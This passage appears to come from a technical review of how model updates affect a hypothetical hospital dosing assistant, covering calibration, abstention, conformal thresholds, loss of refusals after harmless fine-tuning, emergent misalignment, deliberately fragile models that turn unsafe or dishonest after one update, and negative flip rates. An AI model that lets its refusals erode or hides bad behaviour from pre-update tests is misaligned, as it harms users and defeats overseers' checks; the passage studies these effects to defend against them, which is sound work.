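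Calibration error can't replace either measure: in *CALIBER* (2026), some of the training methods that ranked answers slightly better had higher calibration errors.

### More abstention without better choices

An update may also make a model abstain more often, which a tester can mistake for progress without counting the good answers it has stopped giving. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, 300 of which had answers involving features that the game's wiki described only after March 2025. The system could search only older pages, so the right response to those questions was to admit that it didn't know.

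Thakur and colleagues included models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain, along with the originals. Two of them, called Trust-Align, gave these results:

| Model | Correct abstentions | Accuracy, all answerable questions | Accuracy, attempted questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
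| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

The smaller fine-tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, yet its accuracy on those was almost the same as the original model's. It had barely improved at choosing which answerable questions to attempt. The original model scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that the fine-tuned model declined, not far below its average of 49.1%.

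Fine-tuning shifted both models along the trade-off between abstaining and answering but did not improve the trade-off itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. The test was somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, which was trained to abstain whenever the retrieved documents lack the answer, because *DeclineCraft* also accepts correct answers from memory.

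A third model, Abstain-R1, had a correct abstention rate of 87.7%, compared with 35.7% for the same 3B original. But Abstain-R1 used its own prompt, and when Thakur and colleagues gave that prompt to the original model, its rate rose to 75.7%. Most of the apparent effect of the fine-tuning could therefore come from the prompt.

Changes to the search software also had a large effect. Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, allowing up to two further rounds of search lowered correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4% on average, while accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The extra pages sometimes led a model to answer about something similar to the subject of the question. One model correctly declined a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it found a page about the older Magma Cube and described that.

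### Temperature scaling

When scores have shifted but still rank answers well, a developer can refit the threshold or rescale the scores. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists temperature scaling among the methods for correcting a finished model's confidence. Before a model assigns probabilities to the possible answers, it gives each one a raw score *z*. Temperature scaling divides these raw scores by a single number *T*:

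$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Setting *T* = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher *T* brings them closer together, and a lower one pushes them apart. If there are two possible answers, *T* = 2 turns a confidence of 95% into 81%. The developer runs the model on labelled questions and picks the *T* that minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the rescaled probability of the correct answer. If only a stated confidence is available, the developer can apply the same formula to two options, "right" and "wrong".

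Dividing by *T* never changes which answer has the highest probability, and it usually barely changes how questions rank by confidence. It can correct the overconfidence that Moon measured after preference training, but it can't identify which answers are doubtful. The fitted *T* also applies only to the version that produced the raw scores. If halving the raw scores corrects an overconfident version and the next version is already well calibrated, halving the next version's scores will make it underconfident.

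Refitting one number takes little data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Li and Yang, 2026) found that 50 labelled examples were enough to recover most of the lost calibration, because a model's ranking carries over to new conditions better than its confidence levels do. The questions had changed in that study, whereas an update changes the model, so a developer should check the ranking before relying on so few examples.

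### Conformal thresholds

Unlike temperature scaling, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee about errors. Its simplest form applies to questions with a fixed list of possible answers. The system returns a set of those answers, and the method guarantees how often the set will contain the right one.

The tester needs *n* labelled questions and a score *V* for each that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer. If α is the acceptable failure rate, the tester sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position *k* as the threshold:

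$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad \hat{q} = V_{(k)}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the system keeps every answer *y* for which 1 − *p*(*y*) is at most *q̂*. With 99 labelled questions and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If the 90th score is 0.75, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 25%. Suppose the model gives 60% to "15 milligrams per kilogram", 30% to "10" and 10% to "20". The system keeps "15" and "10", and the software can pass the question to the pharmacist because more than one answer remains.

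The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the same process produced all 100 scores, 99 from the labelled questions and one from the new question, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 positions. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

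The 90% guarantee applies to all sets taken together, not to single-answer sets alone, so a hospital that shows nurses only single answers must still measure selective risk. The number of labelled questions, *n*, also limits how strict the guarantee can be. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that α can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so a failure rate of 1% requires at least 99 questions.

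### Why the guarantee lapses

If the provider replaces the model, the 99 stored scores come from the old version and the new score comes from its replacement, so the new score is no longer equally likely to hold any position. If the new version tends to give correct answers a lower probability, its scores will land in the top ten positions more than 10% of the time, and the sets will miss the correct answer too often.

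Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, prove that the guarantee can fail when the distribution of scores changes, even if the questions stay the same. They also measured the damage from changes much smaller than switching to a new model. They ran eight small models in 12 configurations, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures, and aimed for sets of answers that include the right one 90% of the time.

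Thresholds fitted in the configuration that the system would use, with 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, produced sets of answers that contained the right one 90.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The average fell to 63.9% with thresholds from the other 11 configurations, and to 50.8% with the worst threshold for each model. A low temperature concentrates probability on the model's first choice, so a correct second choice is more likely to be left out of the set.

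The damage was hard to predict. On a test of common-sense questions the average fell only to 82.7%, and in some cases the old threshold was too cautious instead. A developer can't assume that a small change to the model has a small effect on the guarantee, and can't rely on a standard safety margin.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried fitting a threshold to every configuration and using the most cautious one. This brought the rate back to the target in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. The method suits a provider that switches between a few known settings, but nobody can fit a threshold to a version that doesn't exist yet.

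### Refitting on the old questions

Exchangeability fails because the old and new scores come from different models. The tester can restore the guarantee by running the new model on the old questions, grading its answers against the old reference answers, and recalibrating on the new scores and grades. *C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds during training, similarly argues that the guarantee holds for each successive checkpoint of a model separately if the tester recalibrates on that checkpoint.

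*ConformalGuard* (2026) gives stricter advice. After any update to the model that produces the scores, the developer should freeze that model, collect and score a fresh set of labelled examples, and only then put the system into use. Fresh examples are safer because the new version may have trained on the old questions, for instance if the hospital added them to its fine-tuning data, and would then do better on them than on the nurses' questions. The nurses may also have started asking different things.

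To measure how much a change in the questions can matter, Salem and colleagues fitted a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions to half. With Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. It still did so in 31% of trials when a different model's scores determined which questions were hard.

Their method controls selective risk directly. For each possible threshold, it counts the labelled questions that the system would answer, *n*, and the errors among them, *e*. It then calculates an upper limit for the true error rate, using a standard formula known as the Clopper-Pearson bound:

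$$U = F^{-1}_{\text{Beta}}\left(1-\delta;\ e+1,\ n-e\right)$$

Here *F*<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the beta distribution, and δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate exceeds *U*. The method picks the threshold with the highest coverage for which *U* is at most 10%. With δ = 0.05, it allows at most four errors in 100 answers, because *U* is 8.9% with four errors and 10.2% with five. Even with no errors, the system needs at least 29 answered questions to pass.

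Salem and colleagues then changed only the prompt given to Qwen3-4B:

| Prompt | Errors, old threshold | Errors, refitted | Coverage, old threshold | Coverage, refitted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 7.3% | 7.3% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| More formal wording | 7.8% | 7.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 6.7% | 67.4% | 36.0% |

Formal wording made little difference. Asking for reasoning raised errors to twice the permitted rate. Refitting the threshold brought them back under the limit, but the system then answered fewer than half as many questions as it had under the original prompt. Salem and colleagues explain the failure by the model becoming less confident in its answers overall. That can't be the whole explanation, because a uniform drop in confidence would make the old threshold stricter and so reduce errors. Coverage fell while errors rose, so the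 new prompt must also have made the model less accurate or its confidence scores worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

Compression had a similar effect. Salem and colleagues refitted the threshold after compressing three models from 16 to 4 bits. The average error rate stayed below 10%, and each model lost less than 4 points of accuracy. But coverage fell from 84.9% to 75.6% for Qwen3-4B, and from 29.4% to 5.8% for Gemma-3-4B. A hospital that monitored only accuracy and the error rate would not see why the pharmacist was receiving many more questions.

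A refitted threshold also needs to be checked on questions that were not used to choose it. Even when neither the model nor the prompt changed, error rates in these experiments exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the intended 5%. This is probably partly because the method tries 100 thresholds on the same questions and keeps the most permissive one that passes. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold chosen this way as a separate statistical problem.

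### Confidence signals that change or disappear

Refitting a threshold assumes that the new version still provides the same kind of score. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro returned token probabilities to developers but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, and that Claude models never have. A developer who had fitted a threshold to Gemini 2.5 Pro's token probabilities would have no probabilities to compare with it after switching to 3.1 Pro.

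Access to token probabilities can also depend on how the developer reaches the model. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) obtained them for Gemini through Google's Vertex AI service, but the native Gemini API did not provide them. Reports conflict on OpenAI's models. Hsiao used token probabilities from GPT-5.4, but *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found none available for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6. The two studies may have used different settings.

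The usual substitute is stated confidence, but the best method has also changed between versions. Hsiao asked 18 models to judge the quality of other texts. In the GPT-5 generation, stated confidence worked better than token probabilities on subjective questions, contrary to the usual advice for older models. Hsiao also warned the models that they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue for both possible verdicts. With such prompts, the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 8.9% to 3.8%. With both instructions, the newer models lost little accuracy, but the older ones lost a significant amount. A developer who changes versions may therefore need to refit the prompt that asks for confidence as well as the threshold.

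Even a clear improvement can make an old threshold useless. In a small study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to match anonymous texts to their authors. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy rose from 25% to 63% and average confidence fell from 86% to 64%, so the two nearly matched. A developer who had required 95% confidence from GPT-4o to offset its overconfidence would probably reject most of the newer model's answers, including many right ones, by keeping that threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol's good calibration here doesn't carry over to the earlier example, where it was 98% confident on a different kind of task.

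Newer models are not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models with the Brier score, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst result in the study and worse than Google's previous generation. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting and 0.141 at the low setting. A provider could therefore change a model's calibration by changing its default reasoning setting.

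Developers can rarely look these figures up. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) checked the reports that companies published with their models, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration measurements for any release it lists after GPT-4. Some reports gave accuracy on factual questions, but a developer can't use accuracy alone to decide where to set a threshold.

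## How harmless updates weaken safety behaviour

A confidence threshold withholds answers that are likely to be wrong, but it lets through a correct answer to a question the model should refuse. If someone asks the hospital's assistant how much of a drug would kill a child, the hospital depends on the model's training to refuse. Fine-tuning can weaken that training even when the new examples have nothing to do with harm, just as it can make a model stop asking for missing information.

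### The 2023 finding and its replications

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary requests with helpful replies. They then sent each model harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies. After one pass through one collection, Alpaca, the share of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. Another collection, Dolly, had a similar effect. Refusals of requests about malware and fraud were among those that weakened most.

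Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two of them on Alpaca examples, either changing all the weights or training only an adapter. They measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, and accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model and method | Harmful compliance: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
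|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

The largest losses of safety are also the easiest to notice, because the model's general ability falls too. When all its weights were trained, Llama lost nearly 14 points on MMLU after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues call the loss of general ability mild, but few developers would release such a model. With an adapter trained on 5,000 examples, Llama lost only 3 points on MMLU but fulfilled 45% of harmful requests. This result is more worrying, because a developer who checked only the model's general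 knowledge would probably have approved it.

Qwen mostly resisted the same treatment, but that doesn't make Qwen models safe to fine-tune. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on 100 school maths problems and rated replies to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama-3.2-3B's stayed at 1.1. This time the Llama model was the one that resisted, so a developer can't judge a model's resistance by its family.

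### Refusals and the first words of a reply

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations for the loss of safety. According to one, safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Each token depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse, and one that opens with "Sure, here is" usually goes on to comply. If safety training has changed little besides the opening, fine-tuning can undo it by changing the opening back. Ordinary instruction data could easily do this, because nearly every reply in it starts by helping.

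Guo and colleagues tested this on two fine-tuned versions of Llama by starting every reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Compliance with harmful requests fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. They take this as a sign that the models still recognise harmful requests. But a model might also refuse harmless requests if its reply had to start with an apology, in which case the test would show only that models tend to continue a reply the way it starts.

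They have better evidence from the models' hidden states. At each layer, they calculated how strongly the model favoured starting its reply with refusing words and with complying words. After fine-tuning, the score for refusing words still rose in the later layers, but the score for complying words rose higher. This resembles what Shi and colleagues found for false-premise questions, where a signal survived fine-tuning but the model's answers no longer reflected it.

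Guo and colleagues also copied the original model's hidden state after the last layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. They conclude that the last layers cause the failure. But a model calculates its next word almost directly from that final state, so copying it would restore the preference no matter which layers the fine-tuning had damaged.

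### How unrelated training reaches the refusals

Springer and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A model's weights define a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights, and fine-tuning moves that point by some amount Δθ. For small movements, the loss of safety is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much a small movement in each direction changes the model's replies to safety-related requests. Springer and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of this sensitivity.

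If fine-tuning moved a model's *n* weights in a random direction, about *d*/*n* of the squared movement would fall in the *d* sensitive directions. For 1,000 sensitive directions in a model with 8 billion weights, that is one part in 8 million.

Training doesn't move weights at random, however, and its direction changes along the way. After training for a time *t*, the movement is approximately

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

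where *g* is the gradient, the direction in which the training error rises fastest, and ∇*g* describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if *g* has no component in the sensitive directions, the second term may have one. Movement in those directions then grows with *t*², and the damage, which depends on the square of the movement, grows with *t*⁴. Doubling the length of training would multiply the early damage by 16. A fine-tune could therefore look safe at an early checkpoint and fail soon afterwards.

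The proof covers only the early part of training and assumes that the path bends towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues didn't measure this bending in real models because it takes too much computation. In their experiments, Llama-3.2-3B was no more harmful after they trained its adapter on school maths, which contradicts their claim that fine-tuning always increases harmfulness.

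After each fine-tune, the researchers measured how far the weights had moved in the sensitive directions. When all the weights were trained, this movement was larger for most of the datasets that damaged safety badly. When only adapters were trained, it didn't predict the damage, which makes the measurement less useful because many developers train only adapters.

### Equal scores before an update, different scores after it

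Two models can do equally well on a safety test and respond very differently to the same update. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives an example. The researchers began with a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused harmful requests. They made it safe again by training it to lower the scores of probes that detected harmfulness in its hidden states. They kept refitting the probes as the hidden states changed.

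On 40 harmful requests, one probe-trained version averaged 0.09 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.11. The researchers then trained an adapter for each model on the same 400 harmless conversations. The probe-trained version's average rose to 0.83, while the ordinary model's rose only to 0.12. Three other probe-trained versions also lost their safety. The researchers suggest that the probe training only slightly changed a model that still tended to comply, and that further training overrode the change, but they haven't tested this.

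Another common safety test would have rated the wrong model as safer. When the researchers supplied the first words of a compliant reply, the ordinary model scored 0.59 and the probe-trained version scored 0.07. The ordinary model depended more on the opening of its reply, but it stayed safe after the update. Dependence on the first words therefore can't fully explain which models lose their refusals.

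Guo and colleagues found a similar difference between two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one given extra safety training on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Before fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, neither version fulfilled any of the harmful requests in the test. Afterwards, the first fulfilled 85.7% and the second 59.6%. The model without extra safety training went from 6.2% to 75.4%, so the 256 examples made it safer before the Alpaca fine-tuning but less safe afterwards.

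A provider choosing between two models with equal safety scores can't assume that either model will keep its score after fine-tuning. It would learn more by fine-tuning a copy of each on the kind of harmless data its customers use, then repeating the safety test.

### Narrow training and behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning on bad examples in one narrow area can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2026. Springer and colleagues tested a version of it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. They then measured harmfulness, again from 1 to 5, on 520 harmful requests from a general safety test:

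| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, adapter | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, adapter | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| School maths | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Training on the financial advice did nearly as much damage as training on openly harmful examples in two of the four columns. Springer and colleagues discuss one explanation, which is that such training strengthens a "persona" inside the model that then affects its replies on every subject. They argue that their geometric account complements this explanation.

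No hospital would knowingly train its assistant on bad medical advice, but a large set of pharmacology questions could contain outdated or mistaken doses. These results don't show how many bad examples it takes to change a model's behaviour in other areas, but they do show why the hospital shouldn't test only pharmacology after a pharmacology update. Training on school maths made Qwen3-1.7B almost as harmful as training on bad medical advice did, and no maths test would have revealed the harm.

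The hospital should therefore include harmful requests that have nothing to do with medicine, and report the results for each category separately. Qi and colleagues found that safety behaviour weakens much more in some categories than in others, which an average can hide.

### What tests before an update can't guarantee

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no black-box test, meaning one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, can guarantee before an update that the model's good behaviour will survive it. This holds even if the tester can ask unlimited questions and the update is a single training step on harmless data.

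The reason is that different weights can give identical answers and still respond differently to training. Take a tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. With weights of 2 and 3 it turns every input *x* into 6*x*, and with weights of 1 and 6 it does the same. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. Suppose a step lowers each weight by 0.1 times the other:

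| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 2 and 3 | 6*x* | 1.7 and 2.8 | 4.76*x* |
| 1 and 6 | 6*x* | 0.4 and 5.9 | 2.36*x* |

Before the step, the two versions would have given the same answer to every question. Large language models have billions of weights, which leaves far more room for such hidden differences. Bakman and colleagues prove that the amount of bad behaviour a model can hide this way may grow in proportion to its number of spare weights.

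The theorem assumes that the tester sees only the old version's answers, not its weights. Bakman and colleagues count a model as robust only if it gives no forbidden reply after a training step of any size, a stricter standard than most developers would need. Their proof also uses a simplified network that gives the same answers as the original. Most importantly, the theorem shows that fragile models can exist, but not how common they are. It also doesn't apply to tests run after the update, which can still find the bad behaviour.

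To show that the problem can occur in real language models, Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The fragile Llama gave safe replies to 95% of the harmful requests in one test, but after one training step on 32 Alpaca examples, that fell to 9%. The same step took the ordinary Llama from 98% to 97%. They also trained another fragile Llama to become dishonest when updated, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6% after the update. The fragile models mostly withstood a single step on school maths problems, which are less similar to the Alpaca examples.

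Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces such models. The ordinary models in their main experiment changed little, and the largest drop in any safety score was Mistral's, from 85% to 79%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model from a well-known developer has little reason to fear that a single step will undo the model's safety. The result matters more if the hospital downloads a model from an unknown publisher, who could have made it fragile on purpose.

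The probe-trained Llama and the version with 256 extra safety examples are more relevant evidence about ordinary models, because nobody designed them to fail. One lost its safety behaviour within 75 training steps and the other within about 25.

Testers who have the model's weights can look for other warning signs. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the weight changes in an unknown fine-tune with those in reference models. Some of the reference models were trained to fulfil harmful requests, others to refuse them, and the rest to do ordinary tasks. The resulting score, computed without prompting the model, distinguished harmful from harmless training with an AUROC of at least 0.91 in all four main tests.

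A harmless fine-tune that accidentally weakened refusals would probably get a low score, because the harmless references include ordinary tasks. The method is better suited to finding out what someone trained a model to do than to finding side effects.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

The simplest protection is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples lowered the share of harmful replies from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 500 lowered it to 19.7%. Adding 1,000 brought no further improvement, with a rate of 22.1%. All three rates were far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

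Adding refusals afterwards worked better in later experiments. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to reduce harmful compliance to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. The repair usually had little effect on general ability, although one version of Llama lost nearly 11 points on a reading comprehension test. A model that refused everything would also have zero harmful compliance, so anyone who repairs a model this way should check that it still answers harmless requests.

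Another approach is to limit how fine-tuning can change the weights. Training only an adapter does this to some extent. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it protected both Qwen and Llama after 100 examples, but only Qwen after 5,000. They also tried ASAM, a training method that favours weights for which small changes have little effect on the error. After 100 examples, it lowered harmful compliance from 63.6% to 32.7% in Qwen, but only from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama. After 5,000 examples, it gave almost no protection to either model.

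More specialised methods try to identify the part of the model responsible for safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one called SafeLoRA. It subtracts the base model's weights from the assistant's to find the directions in which post-training moved the weights. If an adapter's changes differ too much from those directions, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along them. The method requires the base model's weights and could discard some of what the adapter learned about the new task.

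*RefusalGuard* (2026) instead describes a method designed to preserve the internal structure that the model uses to refuse. Ordinary adapters trained on school maths substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. RefusalGuard preserved much more of that safety, with competitive accuracy in maths.

Springer and colleagues warn that steering training away from a fixed set of sensitive directions may work only at first, because the training path can bend back towards them. This concern applies less to SafeLoRA, which corrects the adapter's changes after training.

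A developer can also leave out the examples that do the most damage. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the size of the gradient for each example, which shows how strongly that example pulls on the weights. They then fine-tuned models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, chosen in three ways:

| Examples used | Harmful compliance, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance, Llama-3.1-8B |
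|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Choosing examples with gradients near the median size halved compliance with harmful requests compared with choosing at random. In a longer experiment with several tasks, choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety even better, but task accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with near-median examples.

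Guo and colleagues got weaker results from selecting examples by the direction of their gradients. They used each of two methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. After training on these sets, Llama still fulfilled 53% and 67% of harmful requests, compared with 76% after training on random examples. They used a higher learning rate than Bach and colleagues, which changed the weights more at each step and may explain part of the difference.

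Selecting training examples by gradient size would probably not suit the hospital. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients were mostly questions with short answers, because the assistant would normally have replied at length. The hospital's pharmacology questions all have short, definite answers, so a filter might remove many of the examples the hospital most wants the model to learn from.

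Training an adapter and then adding a few dozen refusals looks more practical. When Guo and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama on 5,000 examples and then repaired the model, its scores on general tests stayed the same or rose slightly. But such a repair may not last. The version of Llama with 256 extra safety examples also had a perfect score, yet it lost its refusals after training on 100 harmless examples. The hospital would therefore have to test the repaired model again after its next update.

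## Backward compatibility: counting and preventing lost answers

People who work with a system for months learn when to trust it, and an update can make those lessons wrong. Suppose the hospital's assistant correctly answers all 50 questions about adults' doses, but only 30 of 50 about children's. The nurses learn to accept its answers about adults and ask the pharmacist to check every answer about a child, so no wrong dose gets through. Then a new version gets 45 of each 50 right. Its accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but the nurses still ask the pharmacist to check only the children's doses, so five wrong doses for adults get through.

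In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that when a person makes decisions with advice from an AI system, an update that makes the system more accurate can still make the two perform worse together. In experiments on three high-stakes classification tasks, standard training didn't produce updates compatible with users' earlier experience. Adding a penalty for new errors made the updates more compatible while keeping them accurate.

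Other software can also depend on a model's old behaviour. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) simulated a company that reads receipts with a model and catches fraud with a list of fake names, such as "Nlke". They retrained the model on five times as much data, in which some labels for "i" and "l" were swapped. Its overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but its accuracy on the letter "l" fell from 77% to 17%. They estimated that the chance of misreading "Nlke", and so missing the fraud, rose from 55% to 86%.

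Retraining a model can introduce new errors even when the data stay the same. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on the same 6,000 records and changed only the random elements of training. The models averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second model in a pair gave wrong answers to 5.5% of the cases the first had got right, and about 22% of its errors were new.

### Two negative flip rates

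A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly. Researchers use two rates, and often call both of them the negative flip rate:

$$\text{NFR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{negative flips}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{NFR}_{\text{old}} = \frac{\text{negative flips}}{\text{questions the old version got right}}$$

The first rate is the second multiplied by the old version's accuracy, so it can be much lower when the old version was weak. Sheng and Lu (2026) use the second rate in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They found that Mistral 7B version 0.3 lost 248 of the 449 correct answers that version 0.2 had given on 5,000 maths problems, which is 55% by the second rate but only about 5% by the first.

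The second rate shows users how much of what worked before has stopped working. The first is easier to compare with a change in accuracy, which equals the share of questions gained minus the share lost. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, replaced BERT-base, an early language model, with the larger BERT-large on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose by only 0.35 points, but 2.82% of the questions were negative flips. The larger model must therefore have gained about 3.17%, and most of these gains and losses cancelled out in the change in accuracy.

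Recent models still lose some of their predecessors' correct answers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this for models that judge whether a search result is relevant. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3% of its predecessor's correct judgments with one prompt, but losses were much higher with a second prompt in nearly all model families. A customer therefore can't assume that a published rate applies to its own product.

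The measured loss also depends on how strictly the tester grades. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared OpenAI's models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions. In the latest update, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict grading but by only 0.04 points under loose grading. A user who reads the replies might not notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format could fail. The study ran every question 50 times on each model, because a single changed answer may be due to chance.

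### Counting lost abstentions

Neither rate counts a question on which the old version abstained and the new version gives a wrong answer, because the old version wasn't right in the usual sense. The count below adds abstention. This extension is our own, not a standard measure, and the numbers are invented. The hospital gives both versions the same 1,000 questions:

| Old version | New version right | New version abstains | New version wrong | Total |
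|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 650 | 5 | 45 | 700 |
| Abstained | 50 | 35 | 65 | 150 |
| Wrong | 60 | 10 | 80 | 150 |
| Total | 760 | 50 | 190 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, but errors rise from 15% to 19%. Both can rise because the new version abstains on 5% of questions instead of 15%. The 45 negative flips are 4.5% of all questions, or 6.4% of those the old version got right. The 65 lost abstentions are 43% of the old version's abstentions.

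The new version makes 110 errors that the old one didn't, and 65 of them are lost abstentions. A tester who counted only negative flips would miss more than half of the new errors.

Whether the update is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The new version gives 60 more right answers and 40 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty is less than 1.5 times the reward for a right answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, the old version scores 100 points and the new one zero.

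The table also contains five questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one declines to answer. A benchmark that grades abstentions as wrong would count these as negative flips, raising the two rates to 5.0% and 7.1%. For the hospital, these abstentions are a much smaller problem than wrong answers, because the questions go to the pharmacist and no nurse sees a wrong dose.

Too many such losses would still make the assistant less useful. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes ReFrain, a method for limiting these losses when a developer adds abstention to a finished model. ReFrain either keeps the model's answer or replaces it with an abstention, so it can't create new wrong answers. Its developers set the threshold for replacing an answer by measuring how many correct answers would be lost on held-out examples.

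### Training a new version to keep old answers

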